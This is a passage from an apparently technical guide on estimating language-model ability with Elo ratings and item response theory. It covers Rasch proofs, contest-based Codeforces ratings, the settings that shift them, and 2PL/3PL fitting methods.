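The result holds for any number of questions. Let a model with ability θ answer N questions with difficulties β_1 to β_N, and let Y_j be 1 if answer j is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of its answers is

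ln L(θ) = Σ [Y_j × (θ − β_j) − ln(1 + e^(θ − β_j))]

If r is the number of right answers, this equals

ln L(θ) = r × θ − Σ Y_j β_j − Σ ln(1 + e^(θ − β_j))

Only the middle term depends on which questions the model got right. It doesn't contain θ, so it raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak. Two models with the same r on the same questions therefore have the same best-fitting ability.

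To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

r = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β_j))

The right-hand side is the expected number of right answers at ability θ under the Rasch model. It rises with θ, so a model with more right answers always gets a higher ability estimate. There is no finite solution when r = 0 or r = N. The proof also holds when the difficulties are estimated from the same complete response matrix, because all the models still share one set of difficulties.

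Here are two models that answered the same three questions:

| | Question rated 1300 | Question rated 1500 | Question rated 1700 | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | wrong | wrong | 1354 |
| Model B | wrong | wrong | right | 1354 |

At a rating of 1354, the expected scores are 58%, 30% and 12%, which add up to 1, the number of right answers each model gave. Model A's pattern of answers is ten times as likely as B's, but this ratio is the same at every ability, so it isn't evidence that either model is stronger. B's pattern could be a reason to check for a lucky guess or a wrong answer key.

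Truong and Koyejo stress that the number of right answers is enough to estimate a language model's ability under the Rasch model, which assumes that all questions have the same discrimination, meaning that they separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If discrimination varies, the number of right answers loses information, and a better estimate gives more weight to questions with higher discrimination, which need not be the hard ones.

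The same proof shows that a question's fitted difficulty on a complete matrix depends only on how many models solved it. With 20 models there are 21 possible counts, so the 13,957 MMLU questions can have at most 21 different fitted difficulties, two of them infinite. If a sequential method gives different ratings to two questions that the same number of models solved, the difference comes from the procedure and the order of the matches.

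The same mistake about difficulty appears in work that compares models directly. De Silva and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B ranked lower by their ratings (24th of 29) than by accuracy averaged over categories. They suggest that it answered many easy questions correctly but lost to models that solved harder ones. But all 29 models had the same easy questions, and such ratings don't generally give extra credit for solving hard ones. The rankings more likely differ because averaging over categories gives more weight to each question in a small category.

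### When match order changes the ranking

The proof applies to the best-fit ratings, which sequential Elo only approximates. Suppose models A and B from the last example both start at 1500, with K = 32 and the question ratings held fixed.

| Order of the questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest first | 1483.9 | 1486.4 |
| Hardest first | 1485.2 | 1482.6 |

B is ahead if the hardest question comes last, and A is ahead if it comes first. When it comes last, B has already dropped to 1461, so its right answer earns 25.6 points. Both ratings are still far above the fitted value of 1354 because three matches are too few to reach it.

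The gaps here are under 3 points, but on a long test the last few dozen questions can matter much more. If every model answers in the original file order, and the file ends with a chemistry section, a large K will favour models that are good at chemistry. Shuffling the answers prevents this systematic advantage but leaves some random noise.

### When models answer different questions

Question difficulty should affect the ranking when models have taken different tests. In the next example, the questions within each set are equally hard, and those in the easy set are rated 1400.

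| | Easy set | Hard set | Overall accuracy | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | – | 50 of 100 | 50% | 1694 |
| Model D | 70 of 100 | – | 70% | 1547 |
| Model E | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 1547 |

Model E answered both sets, so its results can be used to compare their difficulty. Its odds of a right answer are 7 to 3 on the easy set and 3 to 7 on the hard set, which puts the sets 294 points apart. C had an even chance on the hard set and gets a rating of 1694, which is 147 points above both D and E, although D has a higher accuracy than C and E has the same overall accuracy.

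Without E, no match would connect C with D, and the gap between their ratings would depend only on their questions' starting ratings. Even with E, the comparison relies on a single model. If E were unusually weak on the topics in the hard set, that set would be rated too hard and C would be rated too high. A benchmark whose models answer different questions therefore needs either several models that have answered every question or a set of questions that every model has answered.

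How to treat a missing answer also depends on why it is missing. If a company ran only part of the test to save money, the analyst can fairly leave the missing questions out. If a model ran out of time or refused to answer, the analyst should usually count those questions as wrong, because the model would probably have got them wrong and dropping them could raise its rating.

A benchmark can also use question ratings to rate the models that wrote the questions. In *MathDuels*, models write problems as well as solve them, and a model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems. An author could raise this rating by submitting problems with wrong answers, since every solver would be marked wrong. So when an author's own answer is judged incorrect, *MathDuels* caps the problem's difficulty at the average for the problems that author answered correctly.

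### What the opponent picture assumes

In chess, any two players can meet, but here each match is between a model and a question. We can compare two questions only through the models that answered them, so a question's rating is relative to those models. Suppose half of a group of models with an average rating of 1500 solve a question, and it gets a rating of about 1500. If a new group that is 300 points stronger takes the same test a year later, and the analyst again starts every rating at 1500, the question's rating will be about 1200.

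To compare the two groups, the analyst must keep some question ratings fixed. Large learning systems have the same problem, and *Psychometrics of an Elo-based large-scale online learning system* (2025) describes fixing the question scale to stop question ratings from drifting.

Keeping the question ratings fixed also prevents the existing scale from moving when a single strong model is added to the list. Otherwise, if the new model starts at 1500 and climbs to 1900 with the same K on both sides, the questions lose 400 points in total, an average of 4 points each on a 100-question test.

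Elo's update also treats a student and a question as the same kind of competitor, although only the student can learn. Abdi and colleagues saw this as Elo's main weakness in a 13-week database course where 521 students made 91,340 attempts at 1,632 exercises. As students improve, they answer correctly more often than their old ratings predict, and each unexpected correct answer lowers the rating of a question that is as hard as before. A language model with fixed weights does not improve during a test. But if a question leaks into the training data of later models, it will be easier for them than for earlier models, and no single rating will describe its difficulty for both groups.

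### Adaptive learning systems

The method comes from adaptive learning software. *Dynamic parameter estimation in student monitoring systems* (2009) proposed it so that a system could update its estimates after every answer, which the paper considered infeasible with maximum likelihood. In *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model*, Sigfrid, Fackle-Fornius and Miller (2024) add that students may learn from the exercise itself, so their ability may have changed by the next answer. Math Garden, a Dutch site that applied the method, had collected about 831 million answers from 714,000 users by 2020, according to *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* by Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues (2020).

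When a system chooses questions to suit the current ratings, the ratings can spread apart indefinitely. Hofman and colleagues simulated 200 players and 50 questions with K = 0.25 logits (about 43 Elo points), giving each player questions they had about an even chance of answering correctly. The spread of the ratings reached its true value after about a fifth of the simulated games and then kept growing. The spread of question ratings in Math Garden's subtraction game grew similarly between 2013 and 2017. The order of players and questions stayed the same, but ratings from different years were not comparable. Hofman and colleagues note that Glicko does not correct for this either.

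*Keeping Elo alive* (Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis, 2025) identified the cause with a larger simulation of 1,000 students, 200 questions and 1,000 answers per student. It compared random with adaptive question selection, and fixed question ratings with updated ones.

| | Question ratings fixed | Question ratings updated |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | Ratings settle | Ratings settle |
| Questions chosen to suit the student | Ratings settle | Ratings keep spreading |

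The ratings spread apart because the system chooses questions using current ratings, which contain errors. An adaptive system gives strong students questions with high ratings, and some of those ratings are too high by chance. The student then wins more often than the system predicts and gains too many points. Hard questions tend to go to students whose ratings are too high, so those questions also gain too many points. The ratings of weak students and easy questions drift down in the same way. When the simulation chose questions by the true abilities and difficulties instead of the current ratings, the spreading disappeared.

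A real system does not know the true values, so Bolsinova and colleagues propose keeping two parallel sets of ratings, which stops the errors in a rating from influencing the choice of questions that update it. An organization that tests language models has an easier option if it wants to save money by giving each new model only the questions that suit its level. It can first rate all the questions with a group of models that answer the whole test, then keep those ratings fixed. In the simulation, ratings settled under these conditions, and they had hardly any bias when the system aimed for questions with a 50% chance of a right answer.

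## Rating models against problems already rated on people

Question ratings can also come from people who tried the same questions. Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests, rates both its contestants and its problems. It defines the ratings so that a person rated 1600 has a 50% chance of solving a problem rated 1600 during a contest. An analyst can give a language model the same problems, check its programs with automatic tests, and place it on the human scale without rating any questions first.

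The human scale also makes a rating easier to interpret. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November 2024 a rating of 1000 was at the 45th percentile of Codeforces contestants, 1603 at the 90th and 2157 at the 99th. But percentiles depend on which people the analyst counts. *CodeElo* puts a rating of 808 at the 31st percentile, while OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts it at the 11th.

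### Finding the rating that matches a contest rank

Quan and colleagues insert the model into the final standings of a real contest. If people with ratings R_1 to R_n took part and the model's score would have put it in place m, its rating r is the solution of

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R_i)/400))

Each term is the chance that person i finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of people ahead of it. The sum falls as r rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

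Suppose 1,000 people, all rated 1500, take part and the model comes 100th. The equation then gives each person a 10% chance of finishing ahead of the model. That means odds of 9 to 1 in the model's favour and a rating of 1882. Strictly, only 99 people are ahead of a model in 100th place. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for solving contest problems, uses m − 1 on the left instead. The choice matters only near the top:

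| Model's place among 1,000 people rated 1500 | Rating with m | Rating with m − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100th | 1882 | 1884 |
| 10th | 2298 | 2317 |
| 2nd | 2579 | 2700 |
| 1st | 2700 | no finite rating |

Quan and colleagues tested 33 models on 387 problems from 54 contests from May to November 2024. They allowed up to eight attempts at each problem and averaged each model's contest ratings. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 1578, around the 89th percentile, and the open model QwQ-32B-Preview reached 1261. All but one of the other models were rated below 700. For most models, the contest ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, because solving one more problem can move a model past hundreds of people. The average over 54 contests has a standard error of about 50 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±100.

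OpenAI instead fits one rating to all the contests together. It treats the model's result against each human contestant as a match and looks for the rating that makes the results most likely, with equal weight for each contest. For a single contest this gives the same answer as the equation with m − 1. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the "1 +" in the denominator, so anyone copying the method should use Elo's usual formula.)

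Averaging and joint fitting can differ greatly when a model solves nothing. Suppose the model has 100 of the 1,000 people ahead of it in one contest and comes last in another. A joint fit gives a rating of 1465, while averaging gives 941 if last place counts as 0. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) simulated each of ten contests 100 times. GPT-4 solved no problems in about half of the simulations, and the report rated each of those 0. Its best rating in a single contest was around 1300, but the zeros brought its average far below that.

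### Finding the most probable rating from problem difficulties

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, use the problems' ratings and leave the human contestants out of the calculation. Let π_i(r) be the chance that Elo's formula gives a model rated r of solving problem i, and let y_i be 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it did not. The rating is the value of r that maximizes

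Σ [y_i ln π_i(r) + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − π_i(r))] − (r − μ)² / (2σ²)

The sum is the log-likelihood of the model's results. The last term comes from a prior, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ that describes which ratings were plausible before the test. Like the penalty on large strengths in a Bradley-Terry fit, this term keeps the rating finite and pulls it towards the middle, here μ.

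Suppose a model attempts four problems rated 1000, 1400, 1800 and 2200 and solves two. With a flat prior, which favours no rating over another, the last term disappears, and the best rating is the one at which the expected number of solved problems is two:

| Problem's rating | Chance of solving it at 1600 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 96.9% |
| 1400 | 76.0% |
| 1800 | 24.0% |
| 2200 | 3.1% |
| Expected number solved | 2.0 |

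The rating is therefore 1600, whichever two problems the model solved. It would be 1185 with one problem solved and 2015 with three. A prior centred on 1200 with a standard deviation of 400 lowers the rating for two solved problems to 1477, again whichever two they were. Four problems are far too few for a useful rating, since the standard error at 1600 is about 270 points. With hundreds of problems, the error shrinks and the prior has little effect.

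### Does solving harder problems earn a higher rating?

According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a model that solves fewer but harder problems gets a higher rating than one that solves many easy ones, even if their pass rates are the same. The paper's own formula rules this out when both models attempt the same problems. At the formula's peak,

number solved = Σ π_i(r) + 174 × (r − μ)/σ²

This equation doesn't depend on which problems the model solved, so the earlier proof that only the number of right answers matters still holds with a prior.

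Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, applied the same formula to six models on 81 Codeforces problems. They gave each model the problem alone, with random solved examples, or with similar solved examples. Some of the results show equal ratings for different mixes of problems:

| Model and prompt | Easy solved | Medium solved | Hard solved | Rating |
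|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, problem alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 412 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, problem alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 412 |
| GPT-4o, random examples | 6 | 1 | 0 | 742 |
| GPT-4o, similar examples | 4 | 3 | 0 | 742 |

The higher average rating with similar examples can show only that the models solved more problems, though Baggio and colleagues take it as a sign that they solved harder ones. The counts by difficulty are better evidence of that, because the six models together solved 43 medium problems with similar examples and 36 without any.

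On the *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaderboard, Qwen-Max and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both solved 14.1% of the easy problems and none of the others, but their ratings are 821 and 617. The formula would give both models the same rating, so the ratings and the pass rates can't come from the same set of answers.

The claim does hold when the problem sets differ, as with the easy and hard sets described earlier. *LiveCodeBench Pro* relies on this to compare one model's results on two topics. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that use a technique called two pointers and 37% of those that use segment trees. But the segment-tree problems had a mean rating of 2629, against 1777 for the two-pointer problems, so the model's rating was higher on segment trees (2495) than on two pointers (1923).

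Ratings based on contest rank can also depend on which problems a model solves, because regular Codeforces rounds award more points for harder problems. In these rounds, a model that solves two hard problems finishes ahead of one that solves two easy ones, and CodeElo gives it a higher rating. Rounds that follow the rules of the college contest ICPC count every solved problem equally.

### Difficulty labels beyond programming

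Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, were early in giving numerical difficulty labels to whole sets of test questions. They covered six datasets and chose the method to suit the records available:

| Dataset | Whose results | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competitions | People | IRT |
| Codeforces problems | People | Glicko-2 |
| Lichess chess puzzles | People | Glicko-2 |
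| GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC (science), Winogrande (common sense) | Thousands of language models | IRT |

They used IRT where they could treat each test-taker's ability as constant, and Glicko-2, a later version of Glicko, for contestants and chess players who improve over time. Of the IRT models, the Rasch model worked best, with a correction for guessing on some datasets.

Ding and colleagues checked the difficulty labels made from models' results by showing people pairs of questions and asking which was harder. The labels matched people's judgments best on GSM8K. Many participants found the ARC and Winogrande pairs hard to rank.

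Six language models generally did worse as the labelled difficulty rose, though Claude 3 Opus did better on some of the harder chess puzzles. Ding and colleagues rescaled the labels in each dataset to run from 0 to 1. The labels can still sort questions within a dataset, but 0.5 in chess doesn't mean the same difficulty as 0.5 in mathematics, and a gap of 0.1 no longer corresponds to fixed odds.

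### How far a contest rating can shift

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, measured how much a model's Codeforces rating changes with the test conditions. They collected 79 contests held between February and September 2025 and kept the 37 that were complete, which had 260 problems in total. The official tests are hidden, so they had language models write most of the 13,691 test cases. They used CodeElo's equation to rate DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each experiment used eight of the contests, two from each of Codeforces's four divisions. Division 1, the hardest, is meant for people rated 1900 or more, and Division 4 is for those rated up to 1400.

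Each failed attempt before a successful one lowers a contestant's score, so the order of submission matters. The study compared submitting a correct program first with submitting all the failed ones first. The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3 in one Division 2 contest. The average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek, it was 17 points with three programs per problem and rose to 70 with more programs.

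DeepSeek's average rating was 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, the easiest division. Each average covers two contests, so chance may explain much of the 1,122-point difference. DeepSeek's two Division 2 ratings were 344 points apart, and its Division 1 average was about 1004, close to its Division 4 average. MiniMax-M2's two Division 1 ratings were about 3010 and 1098, calculated from their mean of 2054 and standard deviation of 1352.

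The models attempted the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2's mean rating was 1832 in one run and 1483 in another, a difference of 349 points, while Kimi K2's varied by only 29. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek solved a single problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points and its eight-contest average by about 169.

*When Elo Lies* also cites DeepSeek-R1, whose developer first reported a rating of 2029 and later gave 1530 for the same version. The paper treats the gap of nearly 500 points as a sign that ratings are sensitive to test settings. NVIDIA's published copy of DeepSeek's later model card labels the 1530 as a Division 1 rating, so the choice of contests may account for part of the gap. *LiveCodeBench Pro* gave DeepSeek-R1 a third rating, 1442, with one attempt per problem.

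### Shifts that come from the contest rules

Submission order matters because failed attempts are penalized. A person submits programs in a real order and learns from each failure, but an analyst who generates ten programs at once has to choose an order. Averaging over random orders is fairest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports the expected rating when ten of the 32 programs generated for each problem are drawn at random and submitted in random order.

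The score for speed poses a similar problem. Quan and colleagues assume that the model submits within the first minute and apply no time penalty. OpenAI gives the model the median score of the people who solved the problem after the same number of failed attempts. According to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, assuming unlimited typing speed adds 200 to 300 points.

Codeforces lets people try again after a failure, so the number of attempts also affects the rating. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and tools, such as a terminal for running its programs. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes most of the remaining gap of about 400 points to the tools, but didn't test this directly.

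The contest rules also limit how well an easy division can measure a strong model. If nearly everyone near the top solves every problem, failed attempts and time decide the order. A model that solves every problem can finish 100th among 1,000 people rated 1200 and get a rating of only 1582. This may be why MiniMax-M2 and Kimi K2 had the same Division 4 average, 1500.5, although their Division 1 averages were 334 points apart.

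Ratings also vary between runs because a model that samples its answers will solve some problems in one run and miss them in the next. This variation has a larger effect on contest ratings when a single problem changes the model's rank a great deal. Running the model more times reduces this noise, and using more contests reduces the noise from the choice of problems.

### Where the human scale does not fit

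If models found the same problems hard as people do, a rating based on problem difficulties would be about the same in every division. The ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* use no ranks, penalties or times, yet they still differ:

| Model | Division 4 | Division 3 | Division 2 | Division 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2052 | 2091 | 2174 | 2040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1695 | 1834 | 1433 | 1402 |
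| DeepSeek R1 | 1502 | 1522 | 1191 | 1319 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 1158 | 1182 | 815 | 809 |

Most models did worse in the harder divisions than their results in the easier ones predicted. *LiveCodeBench Pro* explains that the easier contests rely more on standard techniques, while the harder ones need original observations. Errors in the human ratings may also contribute. In *Setting problem difficulties*, a Codeforces user describes a Division 3 problem rated 2600 in a contest where people with that rating solved every problem in about an hour. If such problems are rated too high, every model will look too strong in that division.

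Results on single problems show the mismatch more directly. OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem with its o3 model, which it rated at 2724 overall:

| Problem | Human rating | Share of o3's programs that were correct | Rating this share implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943A | 1300 | 10% | 918 |
| 1975D | 1700 | 0.8% | 857 |
| 1965D | 2900 | 59% | 2966 |

On the human scale, anyone's odds of solving the problem rated 1300 should be 10,000 times their odds of solving the one rated 2900, but o3 solved the one rated 2900 more often. Human ratings still roughly predicted o3's results across the whole set. It solved most problems rated below 1500 in nearly every attempt and seldom solved one rated above 3000.

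The mismatch also varies by topic. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates o4-mini-high above grandmaster level (2400) on combinatorics but only around 1500 on interactive problems, where the program must exchange messages with the judge. Human contestants were more consistent across topics. Two models with the same overall rating can therefore have very different strengths, and a contest with unusual topics can change a model's rating a lot. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model scored above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems, with eight attempts at each.

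*Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) found that the share of human submissions accepted on LeetCode, a site for practising programming problems, correlated only 0.13 to 0.36 with open models' success. These figures understate the agreement on difficulty, because single right-or-wrong results would keep the correlation well below 1 even if people and models agreed.

Human difficulty labels can also stop distinguishing strong models. In *PerfArena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 100% of LeetCode's easy and medium tests and 99% of the hard ones. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini still scored much lower on hard problems (73%) than on easy ones (99%).

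The fit may also change over time. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900 on more recent contests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points. The paper suggests that contest organizers may have started choosing problems that models find difficult, to discourage cheating. A rating from 2025 contests may therefore not be comparable with one from 2024, even if everything else is the same.

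### What a published contest rating must state

*When Elo Lies* recommends fixing the contests and the submission order, repeating the runs, and never comparing ratings without their settings. The table lists the main settings to report and how much different choices have shifted the ratings.

| Setting | What to state | Reported shift |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | Names, dates and divisions | Up to 1,122 points between divisions |
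| Attempts | How many per problem | 541 points from one attempt to ten |
| Choice of programs | How many the model generated, and how the analyst chose which to submit | 407 points for OpenAI's o1-ioi |
| Order | Fixed, or averaged over random orders | Up to 394 points |
| Time | No penalty, human times or the model's own | 200 to 300 points |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code or search the web | About 400 points, by conjecture |
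| Runs | How many, and how far they differed | Up to 349 points |

The shifts come from different models and contests, so they can't be added together or subtracted from a rating reported elsewhere. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) handles one of these settings well by reporting results on the same 40 contests with and without Python tools.

The report should also give the formula, including any prior and the rating assigned to a model that solves nothing. It should name the programming language, since every model that Quan and colleagues tested in both C++ and Python rated higher in C++. It should also say who judged the programs. Quan and colleagues submitted theirs to Codeforces, while a private set of tests may accept programs that the official judge would reject. A judge that only compares outputs with a stored answer would also reject some correct programs, since 30 of the 100 problems they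 sampled had more than one valid output.

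## Estimating ability with item response theory

On a shared test, a fitted Elo rating gives the same credit for every right answer, and so does the Rasch model. Fuller IRT models let the credit vary from question to question, but they need more data, because each question then has two or three unknowns instead of one. An analyst with a response matrix can work through five steps:

1. Set aside the questions that every model got right or every model got wrong, since they can't help to separate the models.
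2. Choose an equation with one, two or three parameters per question.
3. Fix the zero of the scale and, for the fuller models, its unit.
4. Fit the abilities and the question parameters.
5. Report each model's ability with its standard error.

### What the extra parameters mean

The Rasch model describes a question only by its difficulty β. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, adds a discrimination a:

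P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−a_j(θ_i − β_j))

If a is 1 for every question, this is the Rasch model again. The table shows the chance of a right answer on three questions of equal difficulty.

| Discrimination | Model one logit below the difficulty | Model at the difficulty | Model one logit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

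On a steep question, most models below a certain ability fail and most models above it succeed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) shows one with a discrimination of about 2.45, so the chance of a right answer rises from 23% to 77% within one logit of ability. On a flat question, strong and weak models do almost equally well, perhaps because the wording is ambiguous or the answer is an obscure fact. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, the answer key is worth checking.

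The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a floor c for guessing:

P(model i answers question j correctly) = c_j + (1 − c_j) / (1 + e^−a_j(θ_i − β_j))

With four options, c is about 0.25, and a model exactly at the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%. Pelanek's correction for guessing, described earlier, is the special case with a = 1 and c = 1/k for k options. The true value of c can be higher than 1/k if even weak models can rule out an option, or lower if weak models tend to pick one particular wrong option. Estimating c requires models far below the question's difficulty, and there may be few of them, so it is often safer to fix c at 1/k.

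Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared these equations on eight safety benchmarks, with up to 192 language models. A "right" answer is the one the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and the researchers rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. Adding a guessing floor improved the fit on only one benchmark by AIC, a measure that penalizes extra parameters, and on none by the stricter BIC. The language models wrote free answers, which leave little room for lucky guesses, so the floor could matter more on a test with four options.

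### Where 2PL departs from Elo

Under 2PL, the log-likelihood of a model's answers is

ln L(θ) = Σ [Y_j × a_j(θ − β_j) − ln(1 + e^(a_j(θ − β_j)))]

where Y_j is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers affect the position of the peak only through Σ a_j Y_j, the total discrimination of the questions the model got right. Setting the slope to zero gives

Σ a_j Y_j = Σ a_j P_j(θ)

In the Rasch model, the same equation has no a_j, so the number of right answers decides the estimate. Here each right answer counts by its discrimination. Suppose two models answer the three questions from the table, all with difficulty 0:

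| | Question with a = 0.5 | Question with a = 1 | Question with a = 2 | Weighted total | Rasch ability | 2PL ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | right | right | wrong | 1.5 | 0.69 | −0.19 |
| Model B | wrong | right | right | 3.0 | 0.69 | 1.35 |

Both language models answered two questions correctly, so the Rasch model and a fitted Elo rating rank them equally. The 2PL model rates B 1.54 logits higher because B solved the question that best separates strong models from weak ones.

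A model still gets no extra credit just because a question it solves is harder. If the three questions had different difficulties, both ability estimates would change, but any two models with the same weighted total would still have equal estimates.

Under 3PL, the credit for a right answer also depends on how likely it was to be a guess. The credit is a_j × P*_j/P_j, where P*_j is the chance of success without guessing and P_j is the chance with guessing. For a four-option question with a = 1, a model two logits above the question gets 0.97 for a right answer, a model at the question's level gets 0.80, and a model two logits below gets 0.35. A right answer on a question far above a model's level therefore counts least, contrary to the popular idea that IRT rewards success on hard questions.

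In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use MMLU records from 6,544 model entries to show the effect of the weights. For most entries, they used the probability that the model gave to the correct option instead of a 1 or a 0. On high school government and politics, models with similar average probabilities could have different 2PL abilities. The differences followed model families, and many models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. When Takayama and Shimizu weighted the average by discrimination, the bands nearly merged. They point out that this follows from the equation and isn't evidence that the families are alike.

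The same fit also shows the risk that a subject will count for very little under these weights. The average discrimination was 1.93 in government and politics but 0.16 in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, so a right answer to them earned no credit. Most of the models probably found those questions too hard and guessed, so their answers did little to separate strong models from weak ones. The same questions could get large weights with a stronger set of models. Discrimination therefore depends on the models tested as well as the question, and a low value doesn't make a question unimportant.

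### Fixing the scale and reading the standard errors

Under the Rasch model, the analyst only has to choose the zero point of the ability scale, for example by setting the average ability to 0. Under 2PL, the analyst must also choose a unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction. Analysts often set the standard deviation of the abilities to 1. With both choices, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the models tested, so adding new models can change the other models' estimated abilities.

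A 2PL ability gap can't be converted to Elo points with a single factor. A gap of one logit multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7 on a question with discrimination a = 1, but by 7.4 on one with a = 2. The conversion also depends on the software, because some programs multiply a by a constant of about 1.7, as Takayama and Shimizu's formula does. A discrimination of 1 in those programs corresponds to 1.7 in the equations here.

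With the question parameters treated as known, the standard error of an ability is

1 / √(Σ a_j² P_j(1 − P_j))

Each question adds one term to the sum, called its information.

| Discrimination | Information for a model at the difficulty | Information two logits away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

When a model's ability matches the difficulty of the steepest question, that question gives as much information about the model's ability as four ordinary ones, but when the two are two logits apart, it gives less than one ordinary question because the result is nearly certain in advance.

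In the three-question example, the standard errors are 0.89 for A and 1.48 for B, so the 1.54-logit gap between them could easily be due to chance. A real test would need many more questions to establish a gap of that size. Takayama and Shimizu's simulations confirm that the error in ability estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions halves the error. Adding more models barely improves the estimates for those already tested.

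The formula leaves out the uncertainty in the question parameters. Resampling whole questions, or groups of related questions, and refitting each time gives a more realistic margin of error, for the reasons given earlier for matches between models.

### Four ways to fit the model

**Joint estimation** finds all the abilities and question parameters together by maximum likelihood. The program usually alternates between improving the abilities with the question parameters fixed and improving the question parameters with the abilities fixed. This method is simple and works for any IRT equation, but it spreads the estimates too far apart. The program fits each question's difficulty to the same few answers it uses to compare the models, so some of the chance variation in those answers is counted as differences in ability.

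With two models the gap doubles, as noted earlier. A correction from 1977, described in *The Efficacy of Unconditional Maximum Likelihood Bias Correction*, shrinks the estimates by (K − 1)/K. Applied to abilities, with K as the number of models, it implies roughly this much stretch:

| Models tested | Joint estimate of a true 200-point gap |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 5 | 250 |
| 10 | 222 |
| 20 | 211 |
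| 50 | 204 |

Winsteps' *Estimation bias correction*, part of the manual for a program that uses joint estimation, says the bias is usually smaller than the standard errors. That is less reassuring for language models, because a benchmark can have thousands of questions but test only a few models. With ten models and 1,000 questions, the standard error of a gap might be about 20 points, close to the 22 points of stretch. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 6 points while the stretch stays the same, so the wrong gap looks more certain.

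**Conditional estimation** removes the questions' difficulties before fitting, as the Bradley-Terry fit to split questions does for two models at a time. If exactly one of three models solved a question, the chance that it was model A is

e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B + e^θ_C)

If A's odds of a right answer are three times B's and three times C's, and only one of the three solved the question, the chance that it was A is 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 60%. If two of them solved it, the possible pairs AB, AC and BC have weights of 3, 3 and 1, so the chance that A was one of the two is 6 in 7. The analyst chooses the abilities that make all the observed patterns most likely, which avoids the stretch. Truong and Koyejo describe the more usual form, which removes the abilities and estimates the difficulties. It works only for the Rasch model, because under 2PL the number of right answers no longer contains all the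 information about ability.

**Marginal estimation** treats the abilities as random draws from a population, usually a bell curve. It averages the likelihood over all possible abilities, rather than finding the best one for each model, and fits only the question parameters. The fitting alternates between two steps. The first calculates how plausible each ability is for each model, given the current question parameters. The second adjusts those parameters until the expected number of right answers to each question matches the actual number or, under 2PL, until a similar set of equations holds. A separate calculation at the end gives the abilities.

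Marginal estimation works for 2PL and 3PL, and its estimates of the question parameters become accurate as the number of models grows. But language models are hardly a random sample, because researchers choose which ones to test and many are variants of one another. An analyst with ten models and thousands of questions may do better to average over the questions instead of the models.

**Bayesian estimation** adds a prior for the abilities, the question parameters or both, as in the contest ratings described earlier. The program can find the most probable set of values, or it can draw thousands of plausible sets and use their spread to give margins of error. Without a prior, a model that answers every question correctly gets an infinite ability. With a standard bell curve as the prior on ability, a model that correctly answers 10 out of 10 questions of difficulty 0 gets 1.63, and one that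 correctly answers 100 out of 100 gets 3.36.

A prior can also change the order of models that answered different numbers of questions. All the questions in this example have difficulty 0:

| | Right answers | Ability without a prior | Ability with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.24 |
| Model D | 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.31 |

C has the higher accuracy, but ten answers are weak evidence, so the prior pulls its estimated ability further towards zero than D's. Whether C should rank below D is debatable, but the analyst should at least report how many questions each model answered and whether the order depends on the prior.

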